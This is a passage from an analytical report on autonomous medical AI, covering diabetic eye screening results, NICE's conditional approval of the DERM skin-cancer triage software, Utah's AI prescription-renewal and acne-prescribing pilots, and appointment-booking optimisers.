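The software reported disease in 25 of the 81, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the other group, but nobody had told the people in that group that anything was wrong. It may be more useful to compare the number of people who saw a provider, which was 16 among those the software had selected and 18 in the comparison group. None of those 18 turned out to have the disease.

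Many of the referrals were probably unnecessary. A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The FDA had not cleared the software for people under 22. Abràmoff was one of the trial's authors.

Nine of the 25 did not have the follow-up visit within six months. Adults seem no more likely to attend. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, includes an American study in which 35.5% of patients attended follow-up when software assisted the human graders, compared with 12% when it did not. That is a large improvement, but most patients still did not go. If a clinic installs the camera but has nobody to telephone these patients, it detects disease without arranging care for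 it.

### The developer's promise

Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) states in a brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The 2026 review of retinal care describes this as an exceptional contractual arrangement in which the manufacturer, not the clinician, takes the liability. This is consistent with the AMA's policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures.

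How much the company's promise covers depends on what "performance" means. A test with a sensitivity of 87% is performing as expected when it misses 31 people in 1,000, who could include a patient with a bleeding retina. All 31 may have a claim if the company is liable for each wrong result, but none does if it is liable only when the software falls short of its advertised accuracy. The company's contracts with clinics, which patients don't sign, would have to settle this.

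On either reading, the wording covers the algorithm but not the care around it. If a nurse mistakenly tests someone who has complained of floaters, or a clinic loses a positive result, the clinic presumably remains responsible. The promise probably also excludes glaucoma, which the software was never designed to detect. Even so, a patient harmed by a wrong result has an identifiable company to pursue, which is not the case with most medical software.

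### DERM and the urgent cancer pathway

When a family doctor in England suspects skin cancer, the patient joins an urgent National Health Service (NHS) pathway that should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Only about 6% of these patients have it, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Most of the others wait for a dermatologist to rule it out.

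DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to shorten that queue. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscope, a magnifying attachment. The software places the lesion in one of seven categories, including melanoma, other cancers, pre-cancers and benign lesions. If the lesion's features fit more than one category, the software assigns the most serious. An NHS dermatologist reviews every case that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If the label is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the image, and send the patient advice to keep watching the lesion.

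About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are ineligible, for example because hair covers them or they are on a nail, palm or sole. These go to a person from the start.

### NICE's change of mind

NICE's draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After objections to how the committee had reached that position, a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. Under that framework, a technology can be used while researchers collect more data if its likely benefits and the available safeguards justify doing so. The panel thought they did in this case, and in May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years, with conditions.

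Skin Analytics has to show each year that it is collecting the evidence, and submit it at the end. Hospitals have to monitor DERM's accuracy, and a clinician has to review its results for anyone with black or brown skin, because the studies included almost no such patients. In one study, no participants had black skin, and in another, 1% did. The company's data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

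NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that hospitals should obtain informed consent before using DERM. It advises them to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks the software's decisions to discharge patients, and allows them to stop these checks once they are confident in how the software is working locally.

### Missed cancers

In October 2023, EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023), a press release from a European dermatology association, reported that the software's newest version had found all 59 melanomas in the study sample. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 94%, and later figures are close to that. NICE cites company data from NHS services with a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and 97% for all skin cancers. In a company-led study, a version called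 DERM+ found 93.7% of melanomas, according to Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026).

Dermatologists miss cancers too, so DERM should be compared with them. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found a sensitivity of 94.0% for DERM and 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. Several of the researchers work for Skin Analytics. In another study that NICE considered, DERM found 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw the patients in person found 93.8%, though the dermatologists cleared far more of the harmless lesions. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is weaker than evidence that it is as good. Yet Skin Analytics (2026) describes DERM as "independently proven" to perform at least as well as a dermatologist in person.

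The company also reports that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). This appears to be the share of cleared patients who are free of cancer, so it needs the same caution as the Dutch eye results. A clinic that discharged every urgent referral unseen would be right about 94% of the time. At 99.5%, about one in 200 discharged patients has an undiagnosed cancer.

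### What second readers catch

The best independent evidence comes from Salford, near Manchester, where Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital (*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). A dermatologist checked every proposed discharge. Excluding images that DERM could not analyse, dermatologists reviewed 311 cases, agreed to discharge 231 and called in the other 80. Four of those 80 had a cancer that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

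Without a second reader, the hospital would have sent all four home. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that abolishing human review may be premature. Four cases at one hospital are too few to give a reliable error rate, and nobody took biopsies from the 231 people whom both the software and the dermatologist cleared, so the number of missed cancers could be higher.

Reviewing DERM's discharges takes up the time that DERM is supposed to save. In Salford, second readers called in 20 people for each cancer they found. At two other NHS trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, according to NICE. The second readers were clearly not just approving DERM's decisions, but most of the people they kept on the pathway probably did not have cancer. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second reader could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 60 people in 1,000 have cancer, that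 would reduce the number missed from three to about one.

Whether two cancers justify the extra appointments depends partly on their type. A few months' delay is usually tolerable for a basal cell carcinoma but may not be for a melanoma. Where a hospital sends patients with each label can also matter as much as the label itself. At Salford, DERM labelled one invasive melanoma as an actinic keratosis, a common pre-cancer. The patient still saw a dermatologist because Salford sends these cases to a clinic, but Earnshaw and colleagues point out that a hospital that gave them low priority could have delayed the diagnosis considerably.

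Research on discharges with no second reader is only starting to appear. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, which discharged 31% and 25% of their patients on DERM's decision alone. The researchers described missed cancers as rare and found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. These results are encouraging, but discharged patients have no biopsy, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient returns or someone checks for it.

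Hospitals are adopting DERM before that research is finished. Twenty-five NHS trusts already use it, and all 18 in the South East of England, a region of 9 million people, are due to start from autumn 2026. Stanciuc reports that this rollout will last three years, which would take it past May 2028, when NICE's evidence period ends and NICE could withdraw its support. NICE had advised hospitals to consider this when negotiating the length of their contracts. Skin Analytics has also launched DERM Zero, a version for ordinary smartphones that needs no dermoscope, and wants to see it in pharmacies. NICE's assessment covered only images taken with a dermoscope inside a hospital dermatology service.

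### Diseases the tests do not look for

In the eye trial, the expert readers noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software referred five of them, presumably because of retinopathy or by mistake, since it was not designed to detect glaucoma. It also failed to refer 13 of 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants possibly had glaucoma but were not referred. They add that the case for glaucoma screening is much less well established than that for retinopathy screening.

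DERM has similar gaps. It cannot check the rest of the skin for lesions that nobody had noticed, as a dermatologist can in person, though experts advising NICE said staff shortages had already made full-body checks impractical. It also recognises only a handful of benign conditions, so a patient urgently referred with what turns out to be an inflammatory disease may learn that it is not cancer without learning what it is, and then wait longer for a routine appointment.

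A test can meet the standard of competent care without detecting every disease. A nurse who measures blood pressure has not failed a patient by missing a cataract, but an ophthalmologist who examines a retina and overlooks clear signs of glaucoma may have been negligent. Whether the software is more like the nurse or the ophthalmologist depends on what it replaces. A man who has not seen an eye doctor in six years clearly benefits from a test for one disease, and it would be odd to withhold it because it cannot detect others. But if he used to have a full examination every year and stops because the software cleared him, he is no longer checked for other eye diseases, and he may not realise it.

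It could become common for patients to take the software's test instead of having an ordinary eye examination. After the ACCESS trial, 85% of the people who had taken the test said they would be likely to choose it next time, and 57% said the same of an ordinary examination. The duty of care therefore includes what the clinic tells the patient. A clinic that finds no diabetic eye disease can accurately say so, but it can't conclude from that result that the patient's eyes are fine.

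The argument that some examination is better than none is weaker for DERM. Its patients have already seen a doctor who was worried enough to refer them, and if DERM discharges them, they lose the dermatologist's assessment they were about to receive. The software therefore has to be about as good as that assessment, including anything else the dermatologist would have noticed.

### Whose interest a discharge serves

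Most patients whom DERM discharges probably benefit, because their lesions are harmless and they find out sooner, without a trip to hospital. Other patients may also benefit, since NICE reports a backlog of 441,000 dermatology referrals, including people with painful conditions such as psoriasis. The hospital gains consultants' time. Skin Analytics expects the South East rollout to release 13,500 hours of it a year.

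Doctors may consider waiting lists and cost, but a dermatologist who has doubts about a mole must not discharge the patient because the clinic is full. Hospitals can face the same choice when they set the software's threshold. According to Earnshaw and colleagues, each trust can have the algorithm adjusted to suit its own risk preferences. There is no sign that any trust has loosened its threshold to shorten a waiting list, but a discharged patient could not tell if one had. A fair test of fidelity is whether the hospital would choose the same threshold if it had plenty of dermatologists.

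The prices in NICE's assessment also give hospitals a reason to trust the DERM software early. Skin Analytics charges £30 for each referral whether or not DERM discharges the patient, so it earns nothing extra from a particular discharge. But a check by one of the company's own dermatologists costs another £17, so a hospital that stops using second readers saves that fee as well as its own staff's time.

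Consent gives patients some protection. In the study of 8,391 patients, 86% agreed to let the software decide, so a fair number seem to have felt able to refuse. But patients are only really free to refuse if doing so does not mean a much longer wait.

The argument from capacity also depends on patients benefiting from the freed hours, and the evidence so far is mixed. The two-site study estimated a 62% gain in clinical capacity compared with seeing patients in person. But *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined public data from 24 NHS trusts and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Where waits have not improved, a hospital can't easily justify the added risk to discharged patients by citing a benefit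 to those still waiting.

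## Utah's trials of software that prescribes

Image tests such as DERM check a photograph for a short list of diseases. Prescribing software has to question a patient and decide what to do based on the answers, which is much closer to what the doctor did for the woman with the lisinopril. Companies have been testing such software on patients in Utah since January 2026. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne. In October 2026 doctors still had to approve each prescription before it reached a pharmacy, so neither program was yet making autonomous clinical decisions about treatment. But both companies have agreements with the state under which doctors would eventually check only a sample of prescriptions, after they have gone out.

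### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms and runs for 12 months. The company and both state bodies signed it in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft".

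Authorising a prescription without a licence is normally illegal in Utah. Under Schedule A of the agreement, however, the licensing division will not act against Doctronic for using software to renew prescriptions, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The division will also treat the software as meeting the state's telehealth rules on taking a history and making referrals, and will not require the company to give patients a medical record of the encounter. Nor will it discipline a clinician who was the named prescriber for a renewal but had no other part in it and no contact with the patient.

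All other laws and rules still apply, including federal law and Utah's rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Patients harmed by a renewal can still sue Doctronic. Before asking any medical questions, the company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. It must report to the Office every month, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

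One clause that bears directly on fidelity bars Doctronic from selling patients' data or using it for advertising or any other commercial purpose, even after removing identifying details. This rules out a conflict of interest, since drug companies would presumably pay well to know who takes which drugs. It is less clear how the clause applies to product development. In the proposal attached to the agreement, Doctronic describes using clinical outcomes to train its AI further, and a better product would benefit the company commercially as well as helping patients.

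The 2025 agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but has no clause on insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set a firmer rule for all the office's pilots. Before enrolling any patients, a company must either hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers decisions initiated by AI or insure itself. Self-insurance protects injured patients less, because a start-up that insures itself can pay them only while it has money.

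### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Schedule B describes Doctronic's procedure. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches the name on the label to the patient, and checks Surescripts, an American network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

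The software then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. It also asks about all other medicines and supplements, and whether the patient has had the blood tests that the drug calls for. The software approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply if the answers fit its clinical guidelines. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

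Lisinopril is one of the 192 drugs on the original list, so the woman in the earlier example could use the service. When asked about other medicines, she might mention her ibuprofen, if she thinks of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine. Her old blood test is harder to detect, because the software may have only her own account of whether she is up to date, while her doctor saw the test's date in her record. The list also includes antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but it excludes controlled substances, such as opioids.

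The software has to escalate if the patient's information conflicts, the case exceeds a set complexity threshold, or the patient may be having trouble with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can also send a renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and every renewal is labelled as the work of an AI system. But if the software cannot identify the patient or read the bottle, it gives only an apology and an email address for technical support. Nobody has to tell a clinician that a patient tried and failed to renew heart tablets, although that patient may need them just as much as someone with a readable bottle label.

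Two other companies have similar agreements. August AI's software renews prescriptions for long-term medicines for stable adults and screens these patients for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. It must immediately refer patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. At first, clinicians review both companies' renewals before they take effect.

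### How doctors would withdraw

Doctronic's original agreement has these phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, after they have gone |

The Office has since made the first step stricter. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 renewals within that group and the Office approves. This is an improvement because the first 250 patients might otherwise have included 200 on cholesterol tablets and hardly any on blood thinners. If the groups follow the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors would have to review 2,250 renewals in advance for every group to reach phase two.

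The agreement names several measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score the software must reach. The Office would already know the rate of agreement when it had to decide what rate was good enough.

Doctronic has not left phase one, as far as public reports show. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, reports that a doctor still approves every renewal. The 12-month agreement ended that month, and the Office had said beforehand that continuing would require a new decision.

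### The first five months

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report the main percentages. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Applied to 1,000 requests, the figures look like this:

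| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Software escalated the request | 280 |
| The doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| The doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The headline figures of 91% agreement from the first doctor and 97% from either doctor are shares of the 720 recommendations, not of all requests. Doctors found 31% of escalations overcautious, or about 9% of all requests. The 9% may be too high because Fierce Healthcare applies the 31% only to "clinical escalations". If some of the 280 patients had asked for a doctor, there would be fewer than 87 overcautious decisions.

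If doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the 87 overcautious escalations, they would have agreed with a program that approved everything in 742 cases out of 1,000, or about 74%. They agreed with the software in 91%, so it does seem able to pick out many of the requests that need more attention. It did not pick out all of them. In 65 cases per 1,000, the first doctor wanted something the software had not obtained, such as a laboratory result.

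The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approvals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%. The first doctors' doubts were probably not just noise. Second doctors approved only about two-thirds of the disputed cases, when random doubts should have led them to approve about 91%, the rate at which first doctors approved cases in general.

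The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, offers a more favourable interpretation, that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. To establish that, two doctors would need to review the same ordinary cases without knowing each other's answers, but Fierce Healthcare describes second reviews only for disputed cases.

The evidence has larger problems. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention ibuprofen, the summary would look complete and the doctor would probably agree with the recommendation. The doctors' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the software asked the right questions, which is one of the main things a patient needs from it.

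Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overcautious escalations. Tuning may well help patients, since an unnecessary escalation can delay their tablets. But it also reduces the company's work, and loosening a threshold to spare 87 patients a delay could mean approving requests from some of the 193 whom doctors wanted to see. TechTarget reported that the Office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic needs written approval to amend its proposal, but the proposal gives no numbers for the escalation thresholds, so it is unclear whether changing one would count as an amendment.

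### What 250 patients can rule out

After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had assessed the cases in which doctors and the software disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found that the software might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the Office thought the safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary users.

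A record without serious incidents is reassuring only in proportion to the number of patients it covers. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so a true rate up to about that high remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

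| Patients reviewed with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Chance of such a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Reviewing 250 patients is a good way to find common faults. If the software overlooked something dangerous in one renewal in 20, doctors would almost certainly notice within the first 100. But 250 clean cases would still be compatible with 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in those 250 cases, and there is a fair chance it would not appear among all 1,250 patients in phases one and two. In phase three, doctors look at a tenth of renewals or fewer, so they would need a long time to find it.

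The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise serious errors and that later patients resemble the early ones. To inform phase two, it must count the serious errors that doctors had to stop in phase one. A doctor checks the software's decisions before they reach the patient in that phase, so an absence of harmed patients is evidence about the software and the doctor together.

Newly qualified doctors don't have to complete 3,000 renewals without a serious error before working alone, but they have had years of supervised training, and a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. A fault in the software would affect every patient with the same combination of drugs until somebody found it.

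### The licensing board asks for a halt

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it had taken effect. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a time for "reassessment and clinical decision-making", when a doctor checks for side effects and new interactions and adjusts the dose if necessary.

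The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office said a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they criticized the board for writing outside a public meeting.

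Their main answer was fair for phase one, but a doctor's presence in that phase cannot show that phase three would be safe. The board was worried about software renewing prescriptions without clinical oversight, and the state had already agreed on a path towards it.

### What doctors know when they renew

Critics had objected that Doctronic lacked access to patients' full medical records. Two weeks later, the Office made a better argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It accepted that a full record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses that Surescripts does not, but argued that people who renew prescriptions often work without such records too. Emergency doctors may rely on what patients tell them, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests and pay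 little attention to each patient's recent tests. In most American states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of many drugs from the dispensing history alone.

This is the right kind of comparison, as it was for the eye test, and the doctor who spent five minutes on the phone about lisinopril may be better than average. But what doctors commonly do is not always competent. A doctor who approves renewals without looking at overdue blood tests may be falling short of the standard, and software that copied him would do the same thousands of times.

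The Office conceded much of this. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but software that exchanges text messages has neither advantage. The Office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in the care of long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for. An emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. It is meant to keep the patient supplied until the prescriber can be reached, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

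The Office's other defence was that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril, the diuretic spironolactone and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Doctors ordinarily monitor patients on any of these with blood tests. In the same memorandum, the Office proposed requiring recent laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners and on another diuretic, chlorthalidone.

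The Office considered requiring access to a patient's full record unless the patient agreed to a free video appointment. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the Office feared that the rule would exclude the people with the most to gain. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record or arrange the appointment, and note why any patient declined both. For blood thinners, it also wanted questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor by day 60 and then every three months.

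These are substantial changes for a plan that the state had described as thoroughly vetted. The Office has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The board did not get the suspension it sought, but its objections seem to have made the pilot safer. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June to express concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

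### Patients who run out of tablets

Doctronic defends its software by pointing to what happens to people who cannot renew a prescription in time. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, the company argues that the software should be compared with patients going without medication, and that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem came from obstacles to getting a prescription. In its proposal to the state, the company noted that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

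This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because an eye test on the spot clearly helped patients who would otherwise have missed it. Missing a week of blood-pressure tablets because nobody at the clinic answered the phone is bad care, even if no doctor made a bad decision. But the figure of 125,000 deaths is a poor guide to what renewal software can achieve, since it includes people who stop taking their drugs because of side effects, forget them or doubt that they need them. Pavelle's 30% also includes people who cannot afford their medicine, which faster renewal would not make cheaper.

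The Office cited pharmacists' emergency refills to defend renewing prescriptions on limited information, but those refills also weaken the argument that the software is needed for access. Some patients who run out of tablets on a Saturday can already lawfully get a month's supply from a pharmacist. The software would help most when a month's supply is not enough, such as when someone has moved to a rural county and must wait months for a new doctor. It is not known how many of Doctronic's users are in this position, and they may be outnumbered by patients who have a doctor but prefer an app.

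After three months the Office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages. Phase one could hardly provide such evidence, because a doctor still had to read each request. A convincing test would compare similar patients with and without the service, measuring how often they run out of tablets and what happens to their health. Until then, the possibility of better access is a good reason to run a trial but not to relax its safeguards.

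### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's app has to diagnose acne itself, whereas renewal software relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. The company began offering the app to adults in Utah on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne from clear to severe and picks one of eight creams or gels. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment.

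Nolla's medical adviser explained in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company started with acne because creams and gels treat it well. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, called the condition very common and comparatively low-risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL reported that patients check in every week, and those who are not improving move to a clinician. The check-ins give the software a chance to correct a mistake, which it would not have if it saw each patient only once.

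For the first 100 patients, the Office requires two independent Utah doctors to approve each prescription before it goes out. Doctors and software must agree at least 95% of the time, with no missed exclusions, before the company can apply to move on. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions without prior review and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event would send the whole service back to full review.

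The numerical threshold improves on Doctronic's agreement. If doctors would agree with a program only 90% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. The threshold should therefore keep out software that is much worse than intended. But whether a program passes may depend on how the state counts agreement between the program and doctors. Doctronic's results would fail a 95% test based on the first doctor's opinion but pass one based on the "either doctor" measure.

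The rule about missed exclusions is stricter as written but harder to test, because only the few patients among the 100 whom the app should have stopped can reveal a miss. If four were pregnant, a program that missed half of all pregnancies would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The Office refers to a clean record "across hundreds of cases", which seems to be more than the first stage will provide. Nolla reports testing over 10,000 cases before launch and agreeing with doctors in more than 96% of its internal tests, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed these figures.

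Supporters again argue that the software improves access to care. Nolla says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Its app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit usually costs $150 to $300. But family doctors also treat acne, and pharmacies sell some of these drugs without a prescription. Acne is a sensible place to start because the stakes are low, but this also limits how much good the app can do.

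Fidelity has received too little attention. Medicines mixed specially for Nolla's patients cost about $50 a month, according to HealthDay. If Nolla earns money on these, it has a reason to recommend them over a cheap generic cream. Doctors who check whether a prescription is medically acceptable would not detect such a preference, because both treatments could be acceptable. Reviewers would have to look at how often the software chooses each one.

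### A doctor's name on a prescription no doctor wrote

Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, even when no person wrote it. The Office follows this rule in all its prescribing pilots and presents it as a guarantee that a doctor is accountable for every order. According to the Office, a doctor approves each refill either directly or through the protocol that doctors have set for the software.

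Approval through a protocol is weaker than nominal sign-off. A doctor who clicks through two hundred renewals in an hour at least has each patient's details on the screen, but in the later stages of these pilots, the named doctor may never see them. Naming a doctor is useful because it lets a pharmacist know whom to call and an injured patient know whom to sue, but it does not mean that someone with a duty of care has considered the patient.

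The Office also assures patients that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". This is not quite right for Doctronic, because the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor who only lent their name to a renewal. That may be fair to the doctor, who had no chance to prevent the mistake, but it means the doctor could be sued over the prescription without risking their licence.

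In its May 2026 review, the Office found that Doctronic had claimed in its website terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state later listed revised terms among its changes to the pilot. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, had warned that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

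### Outside checks and the FDA

The Doctronic evidence is weakest in its dependence on the company's own doctors, but this may improve because the state has started an independent evaluation to check the reported data. For new proposals, the Office plans to have outside evaluators examine the medicine and the technology before approval. Nolla met with the licensing board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

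These checks will have to cover much more than a few pilots. In its slides, the state asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Nolla is considering birth control, and its medical adviser would like to treat patients as young as 13. Mello has warned about this kind of expansion, in which a company changes an approved product without facing the same scrutiny again. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, so an app's good record with acne creams would be little evidence that it could prescribe the pills safely.

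The FDA could require stronger evidence, as it did for the diabetic eye test. Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That does not mean it has found the software safe, and it could change its position. For now, software that renews blood thinners can begin with 250 renewals checked by the company's own doctors. The eye test had to pass a trial with 900 patients, judged against a grading centre whose staff did not know the program's results.

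## Algorithms built to the provider's objective: appointment booking and selection for extra care

The doctors who review prescriptions in Utah are looking for mistakes, but software can do exactly what its developer intended and still fail patients if its objective serves the clinic or hospital that uses it. Researchers have studied this closely in two kinds of American software, appointment-booking programs and a score that selected patients for extra care. The disloyalty in them is easy to miss because their designers were mostly trying to use clinicians' time and hospitals' money sensibly. No drug company paid to influence either kind of software, and no insurer was refusing treatment.

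### Why a clinic double-books

When a patient misses an appointment without warning, a clinician sits idle while other people wait weeks for a slot. Clinics often respond by overbooking. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe how current software does this. A statistical model first predicts each patient's chance of attending from records such as missed appointments, postcode and employment. An optimiser then looks for the timetable with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, clinicians' idle time and clinicians' overtime.

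The clinic pays for idle time and overtime, while patients bear the waiting, and the clinic chooses how much weight the software gives to that waiting. Normally no clinician reviews the timetable before patients receive their appointments, so where the timetable affects how soon they get care, or whether they get it at all, the software is making an autonomous clinical decision.

Suppose each appointment lasts half an hour and patients decide independently whether to come. If a patient has a 0.6 chance of attending, a single booking leaves the slot empty with probability 0.4. Booking two such patients into the slot lowers that probability to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but both arrive with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and then one has to wait.

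| Each patient's chance of attending | Slot empty with one booking | Slot empty with two bookings | Both patients arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

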